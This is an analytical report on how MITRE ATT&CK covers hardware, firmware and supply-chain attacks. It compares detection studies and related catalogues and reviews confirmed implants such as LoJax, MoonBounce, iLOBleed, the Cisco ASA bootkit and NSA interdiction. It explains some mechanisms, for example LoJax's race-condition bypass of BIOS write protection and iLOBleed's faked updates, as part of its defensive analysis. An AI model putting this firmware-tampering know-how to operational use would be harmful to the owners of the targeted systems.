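MITRE could add a platform for management controllers, as it has added other platforms before. In 2018, Enterprise had only Windows, Linux and macOS. By March 2020 it had nine platforms, most of them cloud services, and MITRE added network devices that October. But MITRE would presumably want more than a handful of documented techniques to put under a new platform, and public cases are scarce.

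### Who the advice is for

ATT&CK's original purpose also shaped the entries. In MITRE's early exercises, the defending team assumed that an attacker had already broken in and relied on data from its own computers. In 2020, Strom and colleagues still described ATT&CK as concerned with how outside attackers break into networks and operate within them.

Tampering before delivery happens in a factory, in a warehouse or on a lorry, where the data centre's security team has no logs. The server manufacturer and the carrier might have useful records, such as footage of a loading bay or the serial number of each board, but MITRE does not write the entries for them. This may be why an entry for the team that receives the server contains little besides checks on the boot process.

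This explanation is weaker than it looks. Strom and colleagues say that mitigations should help policymakers as well as network defenders, and that a mitigation can be a change of policy. The organisation that runs a network can choose its suppliers, decide whether to accept a box with a broken seal, and have a technician open a sample of servers on arrival. These are all policies it can adopt without the manufacturer's help.

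Enterprise also has two tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, for things that attackers mostly do outside the target organisation, such as searching a company's social media or renting servers. MITRE tells defenders that many of these techniques are hard to prevent for this reason. It could say the same about tampering in a warehouse, but it lists Boot Integrity instead, which a hurried reader may take for an adequate defence.

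### What the logs can show

Strom and colleagues accept that "Detection may not always be possible" for a given technique, and say that MITRE should document this where it applies. MITRE partly does so for hardware, warning in its descriptions that supply-chain tampering may be hard to detect and that security software on the host will not find malware beneath the operating system.

When MITRE introduced detection strategies in October 2025, Enterprise had 691 techniques and sub-techniques, and MITRE published 691 strategies. By April 2026 each total had risen to 697, according to MITRE's release notes. The matching totals suggest that MITRE set out to write a strategy for every entry, whether or not a good one existed. The strategy for hardware supply-chain compromise has three analytics in the same format as those for uploads to Dropbox, and a detection engineer who goes straight to it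 could easily miss the warning in the entry's description.

#### What security products covered in 2022

Security companies' detection rules have to run on customers' computers, so they give some idea of which techniques are practical to detect. At the USENIX Security conference in August 2024, Virkud, Inam and colleagues from the University of Illinois presented what they believed was the first independent study of this. Their paper, *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, compared three commercial sets of rules, from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK. It also counted how many techniques had rules in Sigma, a public collection written by volunteers, but left Sigma out of its studies of missing rules and inconsistent labels.

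The figures describe the products' rules as of October 2022. The table's last column counts only rules that the product's developers rated "high" or above. These ratings aren't quite comparable, because Carbon Black's measure severity, Splunk's and Elastic's measure risk, and Sigma's measure how quickly an analyst should respond.

| Rule set | Rules with ATT&CK labels | Techniques with at least one rule | Techniques with a highly rated rule |
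|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 (55%) | 46% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 (52%) | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 (48%) | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 (79%) | 62% |

A technique counted as covered if it had at least one rule, however narrow. In each commercial product, about a tenth of the techniques had exactly one rule. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, in which attackers use trusted Windows programs to run their code.

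No commercial product had a rule for 53 techniques, or 27.7% of the catalogue. Three of the researchers read MITRE's text on each of these and agreed on nine likely reasons, more than one of which could apply to a technique. They emphasise three: the suggested detection doesn't work well, the target isn't a computer that the product monitors, or the rule would need knowledge of the customer's systems. Ineffective detection applied to 21 techniques, targets such as cloud infrastructure to 13, and activity on third-party platforms to eight. They attributed only three gaps to low-level behaviour in hardware or firmware, and gave Hardware Additions as an example.

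The paper names only some of the 53 techniques. The totals for each tactic narrow down which other hardware and firmware techniques could be among them.

| Technique | Tactic | Techniques in that tactic with a commercial rule | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware Additions (T1200) | Initial Access | 7 of 9 | Virkud and colleagues confirm that it had none |
| Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | Initial Access | 7 of 9 | It had a rule, or was the only other gap |
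| Pre-OS Boot (T1542) | Persistence | 18 of 19 | It had a rule, or was the only gap |
| Firmware Corruption (T1495) | Impact | 12 of 13 | It had a rule, or was the only gap |

Pre-OS Boot and Firmware Corruption may have been the other two "low-level" techniques. They would fit the description and the totals, but the totals would be the same if both had rules and other techniques did not. With Sigma included, every technique in these three tactics had at least one rule, so somebody had written one for Hardware Additions, even if none of the three companies had.

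The study is less informative about supply chains and firmware than the table suggests, because Virkud and colleagues left out sub-techniques, which the products seldom used as labels. A rule for detecting malicious software updates, such as the 2020 update that spread malware to SolarWinds customers, would count towards Supply Chain Compromise as a whole. The technique would then look covered, even though the rule could not find a modified circuit board. Similarly, a rule for detecting malware in a drive's boot sector would count towards Pre-OS Boot, even though it would not help detect attacks on network-card firmware.

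The labels were also inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as specific malware, for which at least two of the commercial products had rules. Of the 296 technique labels on those rules, 37 matched across the products. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a Windows program that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic labelled the behaviour as an attacker controlling a computer and Splunk labelled it as an attacker stealing data. Two products whose vendors both claim to cover Pre-OS Boot may likewise detect quite different things.

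There are other reasons for caution. Virkud and colleagues inferred the reasons for the gaps from MITRE's text, without asking the product teams, and MITRE has since replaced the detection notes they read. They explain in an appendix that they could not release Carbon Black's rules with their data, so other researchers can check only part of the work. They also wanted to study products that monitor network traffic, but found that those products' rules rarely had ATT&CK labels. Those products would have been useful to study because network traffic is one of the few sources of evidence about a BMC that the BMC doesn't record itself.

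Still, the study supports the view that missing data is an obstacle for Hardware Additions. Low-level behaviour accounted for only three of the 53 gaps, so hardware is a small part of a larger problem. Companies also had trouble writing rules for many techniques that take place entirely in software.

#### Coverage and depth

MITRE's own Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with security companies and their customers, raised a related problem in 2026. Its *Blog Posts* include a case study of 144 Sigma rules that use Windows security logs. The Center concluded that the ATT&CK labels alone weren't enough to judge how thorough or how good the detection was. In a second study, it used the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. A high proportion of the techniques had rules, but it wasn't clear from the total that the rules missed some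 ways of carrying out those techniques and were not always precise or hard to evade.

The Center calls the first of these properties implementation coverage, a useful idea for firmware. If a chart shows only whether a technique has a rule, a single rule for flashing tools on the host would turn Component Firmware green, even though that rule would miss a card altered before delivery. Both of the Center's studies examined Windows detections, so they don't measure how often this happens with firmware. But firmware gives attackers more ways to avoid the host's logs than most techniques do.

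Defenders who want more than a chart can run tests. The best-known public collection, Atomic Red Team, consists of small scripts that each imitate one technique. Its test for System Firmware creates a file called wpbbin.exe in a Windows system folder. Windows uses that name for a program supplied by the computer's firmware, so the file could be a trace of a firmware implant. The test doesn't modify the firmware, which is sensible because a failed write can leave a computer unable to start. The collection's test for Supply Chain Compromise imitates malware that spread through open-source code, not a hardware attack.

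A team could pass both tests and still be unable to detect rewritten BMC firmware. A realistic test of Hardware Additions requires someone to walk into the building with a device, and one for firmware tampering requires a spare server that the team can risk breaking. AI companies can afford the server, but the firmware test isn't available as a free download.

### Three catalogues with different rules

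MITRE has made different choices elsewhere, sometimes for very similar hardware.

In 2024, MITRE and several partners published EMB3D, a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, the small computers inside products such as industrial controllers and medical equipment. EMB3D labels each threat by its evidence, which ranges from theoretical work and laboratory demonstrations to observed attacks. An attack that only researchers have carried out can therefore have a full entry without readers mistaking it for a common one. ATT&CK's four categories of evidence are similar, but MITRE uses them to decide what to include and doesn't print them on each page.

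EMB3D is also mainly for manufacturers. It links threats to properties of the device, such as its type of memory, and to protections the manufacturer can build in. A BMC is effectively an embedded device, so a company that buys GPU servers could use EMB3D to write questions for its supplier. It would be less useful after delivery because it is a guide to designing devices rather than monitoring them.

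The industrial part of ATT&CK, called ICS, is a closer comparison because it has the same format and broadly the same rules as Enterprise. System Firmware and Module Firmware were separate techniques in ICS until April 2026, when MITRE made them sub-techniques of a new technique, Modify Firmware. That release was the first to include sub-techniques in ICS. MITRE's totals of groups, software and mitigations for that release make an awkward comparison for Enterprise.

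| April 2026 | Enterprise | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 697 | 97 |
| Groups | 174 | 14 |
| Pieces of software | 821 | 23 |
| Campaigns | 56 | 8 |
| Mitigations | 44 | 52 |

ICS has far fewer known attackers and pieces of malware than Enterprise, but more mitigations. Its System Firmware entry lists thirteen mitigations, while Enterprise's Component Firmware entry lists one, so a shortage of cases can't explain the difference.

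ICS also lists 18 assets, which are types of equipment such as programmable controllers. This lets MITRE say that a technique applies to a particular kind of device, whatever operating system it runs. Enterprise cannot do this for a BMC. The difference probably comes from the readers. An engineer at a power station knows each controller individually, while the security team at an insurance company looks after thousands of laptops and rarely thinks about what is inside them. A GPU cluster is more like the power station, because it has a large but countable number of nearly identical machines, each expensive enough to justify keeping a record of its parts.

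ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a hardware entry under supply-chain compromise, which covers attacks on the supply of specialised chips such as GPUs. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, ATLAS now also lets users filter techniques by maturity. Like EMB3D, it can therefore include techniques at different stages without presenting them all as equally established.

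The hardware entry is brief, however, and ATLAS is largely about models, their data and the software around them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's first scenarios for rehearsing attacks on AI systems included prompt injection against company chatbots, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. That is a sensible priority for most organisations, but ATLAS only names the problem for a company worried about the BMCs in its GPU servers, and the company must go back to Enterprise for advice on firmware.

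### MITRE's reply

Virkud and colleagues showed their results to MITRE staff before publication. The staff said MITRE already advises against treating ATT&CK as a checklist and warns users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique. The most common misunderstanding the staff had met was that ATT&CK contains every kind of attack. One staff member thought inconsistent labels might even be good, because the details of what a product detects matter more than the label.

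This is a fair answer to the many companies that misuse the catalogue. Virkud and colleagues found 19 security companies that had used ATT&CK in their advertising. A firm that assesses cyber risk told them that its customers take 90% coverage to mean 90% secure. The researchers thought it would be unfair to put most of the blame on MITRE.

Strom and colleagues state that ATT&CK isn't an exhaustive list, and they direct readers who want one to other MITRE catalogues of attack patterns and software weaknesses. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the hardware entries are short.

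But MITRE has encouraged some of the behaviour that it now warns against. Strom and colleagues say ATT&CK can be used to find the parts of an organisation that lack defences, and to compare what security products cover before buying them. A Linux team that misses System Firmware because it filtered the catalogue to look for gaps is following this advice.

The reply doesn't address mistakes in the entries. An incomplete catalogue can still be accurate about what it includes. No rule of evidence required MITRE to leave Linux off the System Firmware page, drop physical inspection from the supply-chain entry, or list software updates as the only defence for component firmware. These look like oversights in a part of the catalogue that few people read closely, and MITRE could correct them without finding any new cases.

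ATT&CK could also be clearer about where it lacks a good detection or mitigation. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense does this in a separate project that maps ATT&CK to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard list of security controls. According to Open Security Architecture's *MITRE ATT&CK and SP 800-53*, the Center marks 96 of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in version 20 as having no applicable control. A similar note on the supply-chain detection strategy, stating that logs from the delivered server cannot rule out tampering, would be more useful to a buyer than the three current analytics.

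## Confirmed firmware implants and rogue devices

Investigators have reported more hardware and firmware attacks than ATT&CK lists. In each case below, they found malicious firmware or an unauthorised device on a victim's equipment, or the program attackers used to install the firmware.

### LoJax

In 2018, the Slovak security company ESET found malicious code in the system firmware of a computer attacked by Sednit, a group also called APT28 or Fancy Bear. The US Department of Justice blames this group for the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee. ESET's report *LoJax* (2018) is unusually complete because the researchers recovered both the implant and the tools that had presumably installed it. Most of Sednit's targets in this campaign were government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe.

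Sednit took the idea from LoJack, a product that helps owners trace stolen laptops. LoJack has to survive a thief who wipes the drive, so many laptops came with a LoJack module in the BIOS that could reinstall a small tracking program in Windows. The 2008 version of the program stored its server's address in its settings, hidden only by a one-byte code. Sednit changed a few tens of bytes so that the program contacted a Sednit server instead. Many antivirus products recognised LoJack as legitimate and ignored it.

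Arbor Networks described these altered programs in May 2018, more than a year after Sednit began using them. On their own they were ordinary Windows malware, which reinstalling Windows would have removed. ESET's researchers wondered whether Sednit had copied the BIOS module too, and found three tools that suggested it had. One listed the computer's low-level settings, one copied the contents of the flash chip to a file, and one added malicious code to the copy and wrote it back to the chip. All three accessed the hardware through a driver from RWEverything, a free diagnostic utility. The driver had a valid signature, so Windows would load it.

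Intel computers have several settings that stop software from rewriting the BIOS. The writing tool checked three of them.

1. If writing was already enabled, the tool wrote the new firmware.
2. If writing was disabled but not locked, the tool enabled it and went ahead.
3. If the lock was on, the tool exploited a timing flaw. The lock lets a program enable writing for a moment, then interrupts the processor so that the firmware can disable it again. The tool enabled writing over and over while a second thread wrote the data in the gaps.
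4. If a newer protection was also on, the tool gave up. This protection allows writing only while every processor core is in System Management Mode.

The newer protection arrived with chipsets from around 2008, but a computer's firmware has to switch it on. ESET assumed that Sednit had used the same version of the tool on the victim's computer, and concluded that the computer was either very old or badly configured. Defenders can use CHIPSEC, an open-source program, to check these settings before an attack.

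The implant was a small driver, SecDxe, which the firmware loaded at every start. Just before Windows started, SecDxe wrote two programs to the drive and changed one letter in the Windows registry, so that autoche.exe ran in place of autochk.exe, the normal disk checker. Autoche.exe installed the altered tracking program as a service and then changed the letter back. Replacing the drive or reinstalling Windows did not end the infection, because SecDxe would write the files again. The tracking program could download more files, but ESET never saw it do so.

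The flashing stage was the easiest to notice on a running computer. A program started and loaded a driver for direct access to the hardware. MITRE's Windows analytic covers the program starting but not the driver loading. Once installed, the implant acted before Windows could log anything, so the defender's best chance was to notice the tracking program contacting Sednit's server.

ESET confirmed the attack with a scanner in its antivirus product that reads the flash chip. ESET said at the time that no other major antivirus vendor had such a scanner. The scanner's reports showed that at least one computer was infected, but not when it was infected.

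Secure Boot would not have prevented LoJax, because it trusts the contents of the flash chip and checks only software that comes from elsewhere, such as the boot loader. According to ESET, Intel Boot Guard, which starts its checks in hardware, would have stopped the infected computer from booting. MITRE also recommends Boot Guard in its System Firmware entry, which credits ESET's Jean-Ian Boutin as a contributor. His help may be one reason the catalogue includes LoJax but not similar implants.

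### Other UEFI implants

In 2017, the Chinese company Qihoo 360 documented the UEFI rootkit now called CosmicStrand, before ESET reported LoJax, which it believed was the first UEFI rootkit found in the wild. In 2022, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported a newer variant of CosmicStrand and victims in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia. Kaspersky estimated that attackers had used the older variant from late 2016 to mid-2017 and the newer one in 2020, so the newer one went unreported for about two years. Both variants infected firmware for Gigabyte and ASUS motherboards, many with the same Intel chipset. This suggests a common flaw, but Kaspersky could not confirm how the attackers had installed the implant.

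In October 2020, Kaspersky also believed that its first UEFI find was only the second public case of its kind, but it had overlooked a published case. MITRE's small staff could also miss published cases, since even specialists do.

That find was part of MosaicRegressor, a set of spying tools used against diplomats and charities with links to North Korea. Kaspersky's *MosaicRegressor* reports several dozen victims between 2017 and 2019, but only two had infected firmware. The firmware on those two computers wrote a program called IntelUpdate.exe to the folder of programs that Windows runs at login, and put it back if somebody deleted it. The wider toolset could collect the victim's recently opened documents and pack them into an archive, apparently to steal them.

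A firmware scanner found this implant as well, and Kaspersky found no earlier suspicious activity in its logs. The attackers had adapted code from Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company whose files leaked in 2015. ESET had found strong evidence that LoJax used part of the same code. Hacking Team's manual called for starting the victim's computer from a prepared USB stick, so Kaspersky thought physical access was possible. It could not rule out a remote attack, perhaps through the update system, but had no evidence for one.

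In 2021, Kaspersky's scanner found MoonBounce on a single computer. The company described it in January 2022 and linked it to APT41, a Chinese-speaking group. LoJax and MosaicRegressor added modules to the firmware and left files on the drive, whereas MoonBounce changed an existing core component and ran its malicious code only in memory. A search of the drive for firmware-installed files would therefore have found nothing. Kaspersky could not establish how the attackers had reached the flash chip, but thought they had done it remotely.

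All four implants delivered malware for Windows, but an attacker who can rewrite the firmware could also write code for Linux.

Of the confirmed implants in this section, only LoJax is among the examples in MITRE's System Firmware entry, as revised in May 2026. The entry also lists the Hacking Team rootkit, which MITRE describes as software for use on "some targeted systems". ESET wrote in 2018 that nobody had published a report of a real victim of that rootkit, and Kaspersky had seen no evidence of its use before MosaicRegressor. MITRE lists the leaked rootkit but omits MosaicRegressor, the attack in which investigators found a version of it on victims' computers. This is odder because MITRE has a rule against leaked material, although it may have relied on security companies' published analyses of the leak.

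### Drives, firewall firmware and a management controller

In February 2015, Kaspersky reported that a group it called Equation could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from several large manufacturers. The group first needed control of the victim's Windows computer. A module in its malware could then install altered firmware that survived reformatting and kept a hidden storage area on the drive. Kaspersky found the module while studying the group's other malware and had seen it used against only a few victims. Equation had been active for more than a decade by then, so the module may have gone unnoticed for years.

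The evidence for Equation was the program that rewrites a drive's firmware. An investigator may have to remove the circuit board and use special equipment to check a suspect drive without relying on its own firmware. MITRE lists Equation under Component Firmware as having the capability to rewrite firmware, which fairly describes this evidence.

The entry's other example, Cyclops Blink, infected whole network firewalls. British and American agencies described it in February 2022 and attributed it to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. Sandworm had used it since at least June 2019, more than two and a half years before it became public. The infected devices known at the time were WatchGuard firewalls whose owners had left the management interface open to the internet. WatchGuard estimated that about 1% of its active firewalls were infected.

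Cyclops Blink arguably fits better under Patch System Image, because a firewall's firmware contains its whole operating system. Moving it would leave Component Firmware with one example, a group known mainly for a tool that rewrites hard drive firmware. Neither of the two current examples involves a GPU, a network card or a BMC.

In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, which infects iLO 4, the baseboard management controller (BMC) in many older HP servers. Attackers used it to wipe the servers' drives repeatedly, and Amnpardaz traced its use back to 2020. It could be installed through the controller's network port, or from the server's operating system with administrator rights. Researchers had already published serious flaws in iLO 4, but Amnpardaz could not say exactly how these attackers had got in.

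iLOBleed blocked firmware updates while pretending to install them, then displayed the version number the administrator expected. It did make one visible mistake. HP had redesigned the controller's web pages in newer firmware, but the infected controller still showed the old design beside the new version number. An administrator who looked closely could notice this, but an automatic check of the version number would have passed.

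The case rests mainly on one company's report, and many details about the victims aren't public. It is still direct evidence that somebody used a malicious BMC image against working servers. MITRE does not list it among its examples for System Firmware, Component Firmware or Bootkit.

### Cisco routers and firewalls

In September 2015, the American security company Mandiant reported finding SYNful Knock, an altered copy of the router's operating system, on 14 Cisco routers in Ukraine, the Philippines, Mexico and India. The altered system accepted a secret password and could load further malicious modules. It survived a restart, but the modules did not. Mandiant believed that the attackers had installed it using default or stolen passwords, or through physical access to the routers. It could not say how long most of the routers had been infected.

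MITRE's *SYNful Knock* (2020) places this malware under Patch System Image, which fits it well. A month before Mandiant's report, Cisco had warned customers about attackers who replaced ROMMON, the lower-level firmware that starts the router. These attackers also needed an administrator's password or physical access. Cisco had seen only a few cases and did not name the attackers or their malware.

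MITRE's ROMMONkit entry lists no examples, but its description cites two Cisco accounts, one on SYNful Knock and one on attacks against older devices, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1542.004 ROMMONkit* shows. The empty list is consistent with MITRE's rules on unnamed activity, but a reader who looks only at the examples could conclude that nobody has attacked ROMMON.

The largest recent case first came to light in early 2024, when a customer told Cisco about suspicious activity on its ASA firewalls. Cisco Talos, the company's threat research group, and several partners then uncovered a spying campaign called ArcaneDoor. MITRE's *ArcaneDoor* (2025) dates the campaign from July 2023 to April 2024, so it ran for roughly six months before the customer reported it.

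The attackers used a backdoor called Line Runner, which survived restarts without changing the firmware. They left a compressed file on the firewall and forced a reboot, during which the firewall unpacked the file and ran the script inside. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, said that administrators would struggle to find Line Runner by ordinary means, and published a method for detecting it. MITRE's *Line Runner* lists the backdoor as a Web Shell (T1505.003), which is reasonable because the script takes commands through the firewall's web service.

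In September 2025, British, American and Cisco investigators reported that the same attackers had also changed the start-up firmware of some ASA 5500-X firewalls, after entering through flaws in the firewalls' VPN web service. The NCSC called the implant RayInitiator and described it as a bootkit that survived restarts and upgrades. Cisco had found the firmware changes only on older models without Secure Boot or its Trust Anchor chip, which check the start-up code. Government agencies had asked Cisco in May to help investigate, but the American cyber security agency, CISA, said the attackers had been able to modify the firmware since at least 2024, so the implant may have gone unnoticed for a year or more.

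MITRE revised its ArcaneDoor page in July 2026, ten months after these reports, but the page's coverage still ends in April 2024 and it lists no Pre-OS Boot technique. The bootkit was also missing from the ROMMONkit examples as of March 2026 and from the Bootkit examples as of late 2025. MITRE may intend to record the later attacks as a separate campaign, but these entries don't mention one.

### Devices planted in banks

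DarkVishnya, the only example in MITRE's Hardware Additions entry, robbed at least eight banks in Eastern Europe in 2017 and 2018. Kaspersky, which investigated the thefts, put the losses in the tens of millions of dollars. Someone entered each bank posing as, for example, a courier or a job applicant and connected a small device to the network, often in a meeting room. The attackers then controlled the device remotely, in some cases through a mobile-phone modem. Investigators traced the intrusions to these devices after the thefts, but Kaspersky didn't say how long each had been in place.

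In July 2025, the security company Group-IB described a similar case in a bank's network. A group called UNC2891 had connected a Raspberry Pi to the same network switch as a cash machine. They had fitted it with a 4G modem, so their connection never passed through the bank's firewall. Group-IB did not determine who had physically installed the device.

Investigators noticed that the bank's monitoring server was sending a signal every ten minutes and repeatedly trying to reach the Raspberry Pi. Ordinary tools on the server showed no process responsible, because the attackers had hidden it with a bind mount, a Linux feature that can place one folder over another. Investigators found the program in a copy of the server's memory, where it was disguised as part of the normal login screen. The attackers wanted to reach the server that approves cash withdrawals. The bank stopped them in time, but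 they still had access through malware on its mail server.

ATT&CK covers the hiding technique under the sub-technique Bind Mounts (T1564.013), but MITRE had not added the Raspberry Pi to Hardware Additions by February 2026. Like DarkVishnya's laptops, the device was not plugged into a monitored computer, so the analytics for Hardware Additions would have been unlikely to detect it.

### How common these attacks are

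A case report can show that an attack works outside the laboratory and that someone considered it worth the effort. It can also show what access the attackers needed, although the reports on MosaicRegressor, MoonBounce and CosmicStrand do so only partly or not at all. It cannot show how many other computers have undetected implants.

A few reports give some indication of how often attackers use firmware implants. Two of MosaicRegressor's several dozen known victims had infected firmware, and ESET believed that Sednit installed its implant only at important targets and when it was able to. This suggests that even groups with a working implant use it sparingly, though it doesn't show how many groups have one.

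The detection method also affects which cases are known. Scanners found three of the four UEFI implants, or at least their confirmed infections, by reading the flash chip through the infected computer. An implant that returned a clean copy of the firmware could escape this check, so the known cases may mostly be implants that didn't do this. Kaspersky says that finds are rare partly because few people look at firmware. It also cites the difficulty of the attacks and attackers' reluctance to lose valuable tools, and only these two reasons mean that there are fewer attacks.

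Large collections of security alerts ought to give a better idea of frequency. The biggest one organised by ATT&CK technique comes from the Sightings project. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Key Results* covers about 1.6 million alerts from August 2021 to September 2023. Of ATT&CK's 201 techniques, 173 appeared in those alerts. Including sub-techniques, 353 of 625 appeared.

None of the hardware or firmware techniques is among the 15 most common, which make up 82% of the alerts. The Center's written results don't show whether the rest of the data includes Pre-OS Boot, Hardware Additions or Firmware Corruption. Their totals for techniques that never appeared are also inconsistent. The figures above imply 28, but the Center's *Additional Analysis* gives 61 and doesn't name them.

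Infected USB sticks, which ATT&CK calls Replication Through Removable Media, do make the top 15, ranking twelfth. Windows can log a new drive and the programs that run from it, so security products can produce alerts for this attack, whereas a Raspberry Pi plugged into a network switch may trigger none. The three commercial products that Virkud and colleagues studied had no rule for Hardware Additions in 2022, so counts of planted devices would probably be low even if such attacks were fairly common.

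The data has other limits. Around 90% of it comes from Windows, and nearly 80% of the alerts had not been checked by hand. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Introduction* warns that the data covers only events that somebody found, and that changes over time may reflect better detection rather than more attacks. An absence of BMC implants from this collection would be very weak evidence that they aren't used, since most of the contributing products didn't monitor BMCs.

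Combining sources doesn't entirely solve this problem. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2023) found that 36% of techniques appeared in none of its 22 industry sources. Cyentia cautions that the sources differ greatly in what they can detect and measure. If most of them rely on alerts from ordinary computers, they will have the same gap in firmware coverage.

### Confirmed cases and ATT&CK's examples

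The table compares the cases above with ATT&CK's hardware and firmware entries. It uses the latest revisions described above, from late 2025 to July 2026, so version 20 may have added some of the missing examples. The table isn't a complete list of known attacks.

| Case | Access the attackers needed | How it came to light | Time undetected | Procedure example in ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoJax | Control of Windows and weak flash protection | ESET's firmware scanner | Unknown; related malware dates from early 2017 | System Firmware |
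| MosaicRegressor | Unknown | Kaspersky's firmware scanner | Unknown; infections date from 2019 | None |
| MoonBounce | Unknown, probably remote | Kaspersky's firmware scanner | Unknown | None |
| CosmicStrand | Unknown | Qihoo 360, then Kaspersky | About two years for the newer variant | None |
| Equation | Control of Windows | Kaspersky's study of the group's malware | Possibly years | Component Firmware |
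| Cyclops Blink | Management interface open to the internet | British and American agencies | More than two and a half years | Component Firmware |
| iLOBleed | BMC network port, or administrator rights on the server | Amnpardaz's investigation | From 2020 to 2021 | None |
| SYNful Knock | Router password or physical access | Mandiant's investigation | Mostly unknown | Patch System Image |
| Malicious ROMMON, 2015 | Router password or physical access | Cisco's warning to customers | Unknown | None, but ROMMONkit cites Cisco's accounts |
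| Cisco ASA bootkit | Flaws in the VPN web service | Government agencies and Cisco | Possibly a year or more | None |
| DarkVishnya | Entry to the building | Investigation of the thefts | Unknown | Hardware Additions |
| Raspberry Pi in a bank | Physical access to a network switch | Unusual traffic from a server | Unknown | None |

MITRE lists five of the twelve cases. Its rules explain the omission of the ROMMON attacks, because Cisco named neither the attackers nor any malware. The other six omitted cases involve named malware or a named group, and reputable companies or government agencies published most of them. MITRE might have doubts about iLOBleed, since the evidence comes mainly from one company, but for the other five it looks like MITRE has not kept its list up to date.

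Some firmware implants may be listed in ATT&CK under techniques other than System Firmware. MITRE (2017) defines Rootkit (T1014) broadly enough to include malware in system firmware, so an analyst could have filed an implant there. A defender who checks the System Firmware page for real attacks would not find it.

If MITRE added all seven missing cases, System Firmware would grow from three examples to six and Hardware Additions from one to two. Component Firmware would have three if iLOBleed went there, and ROMMONkit would have two if both Cisco cases went there. These lists would still be far shorter than the one for Exfiltration to Cloud Storage. Most of that difference comes from the public record, which contains few firmware attacks because they are hard to carry out, hard to find, or both.

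For a company with GPU servers, iLOBleed is probably the most important omission from ATT&CK, because it is the only case in the table in which attackers took over a server's management controller. MITRE could add it in one line.

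## Interdiction and tampering before delivery

ATT&CK has no procedure example for Compromise Hardware Supply Chain, but there is public evidence that governments have altered equipment on its way to the buyer. The best evidence comes from leaked documents of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Reuters has also reported that American authorities hid location trackers in shipments of AI servers. That report is well sourced, but it doesn't describe spying on anyone's data. Bloomberg's claim that Chinese spies added chips to Supermicro motherboards is the most famous case but has the weakest evidence.

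An attacker can alter a computer before delivery by interdiction, which means intercepting it in transit, changing it and sending it on, or by seeding, which means changing it during manufacture. Interdiction requires access to a particular parcel, and the attacker already knows who will receive it. Seeding requires detailed knowledge of the product's design, and the altered boards must then reach the right customer. *The big hack*, The Indian Express' reprint of a 2018 Bloomberg article, compares this to dropping a stick in the Yangtze and making sure that it lands in Seattle.

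### The NSA's catalogue

In December 2013, the German magazine Der Spiegel published about 50 pages of an internal NSA catalogue of spying tools, written around 2008. The leaker was probably someone other than Edward Snowden. The tools were for Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit, and several targeted servers.

DEITYBOUNCE hid in the BIOS of four Dell PowerEdge models. According to the entry the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) reproduced in *DEITYBOUNCE*, it worked with six BIOS versions and used System Management Mode to run code while Windows loaded. The NSA could install it remotely or by interdiction. NSA staff noted that, for interdiction, an operator with no technical training could install it with a USB stick.

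IRONCHEF combined altered BIOS code with a physical implant in an HP ProLiant server. The implant connected to I2C, a slow bus that links small chips on a circuit board, and had its own two-way radio. According to the entry in Schneier's *IRONCHEF* (2014), if somebody removed the NSA's ordinary malware from the server, operators could use the radio to get back in, find out why the malware was gone and reinstall it from a listening post. The owner's network logs would not show the radio traffic. A third tool, GODSURGE, worked through a debugging port in Dell PowerEdge servers. The Register (2013) reported that it used common parts that nobody could trace to the NSA.

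A product catalogue can exaggerate, and it is better evidence of what the NSA could do than of what it did. The NSA marked DEITYBOUNCE as released and deployed, but its catalogue (2013) lists IRONCHEF only as "Ready for Immediate Delivery". Neither entry names a target.

Outside researchers later corroborated the existence of IRATEMONK, one of the catalogue's more ambitious products, which hid in the firmware of hard drives. After Kaspersky published its research on the Equation group in 2015, the Finnish security company F-Secure pointed out that Kaspersky had detected components related to IRATEMONK.

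The server implants would not work on a current GPU server because they relied on particular BIOS versions and Windows releases as old as Windows 2000. But the NSA had chosen common commercial servers and worked out how to alter them without the manufacturer's help. *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Der Spiegel, which found nothing in the documents to suggest that the companies had helped or even known. A delivered server can contain an implant even when the supplier truthfully says it has never installed one.

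### Equipment intercepted in transit

Der Spiegel claimed that American spies were intercepting computer deliveries (Associated Press, 2013). A fuller account, from an NSA staff newsletter leaked by Snowden, came out in May 2014. In *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (NSA, 2010), a department head described how the NSA intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment and redirected them to a secret location. There, TAO staff installed "beacon implants", which contact the NSA once the device is running, then repackaged the equipment and put it back in transit.

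The leak included photographs of staff opening a Cisco box and of a "load station" where they installed the implants. According to TechRadar's *Photos reveal NSA tampered with Cisco router prior to export*, the manager called these operations some of the most productive in TAO because they gave the NSA a foothold in networks that were hard to enter by other means.

Der Spiegel published a more complete version of the newsletter in January 2015, with an example that Schneier (2015) quoted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*. One beacon made contact after several months, and the NSA used it to take further control of the device and survey the surrounding network. The archive copy of the newsletter shows that the target was the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. A buyer who had monitored the new device for a week after delivery might well have seen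 nothing.

Cisco's reaction is hard to use as evidence either way. Its *Customer Recommendations* concluded that the published text identified no specific Cisco products, no implant techniques and no new vulnerabilities. That was a fair reading of the text, though the photographs showed a Cisco box. Cisco evidently took the reports seriously, since its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, and by March 2015 the company was sending some equipment to false addresses to make interception harder.

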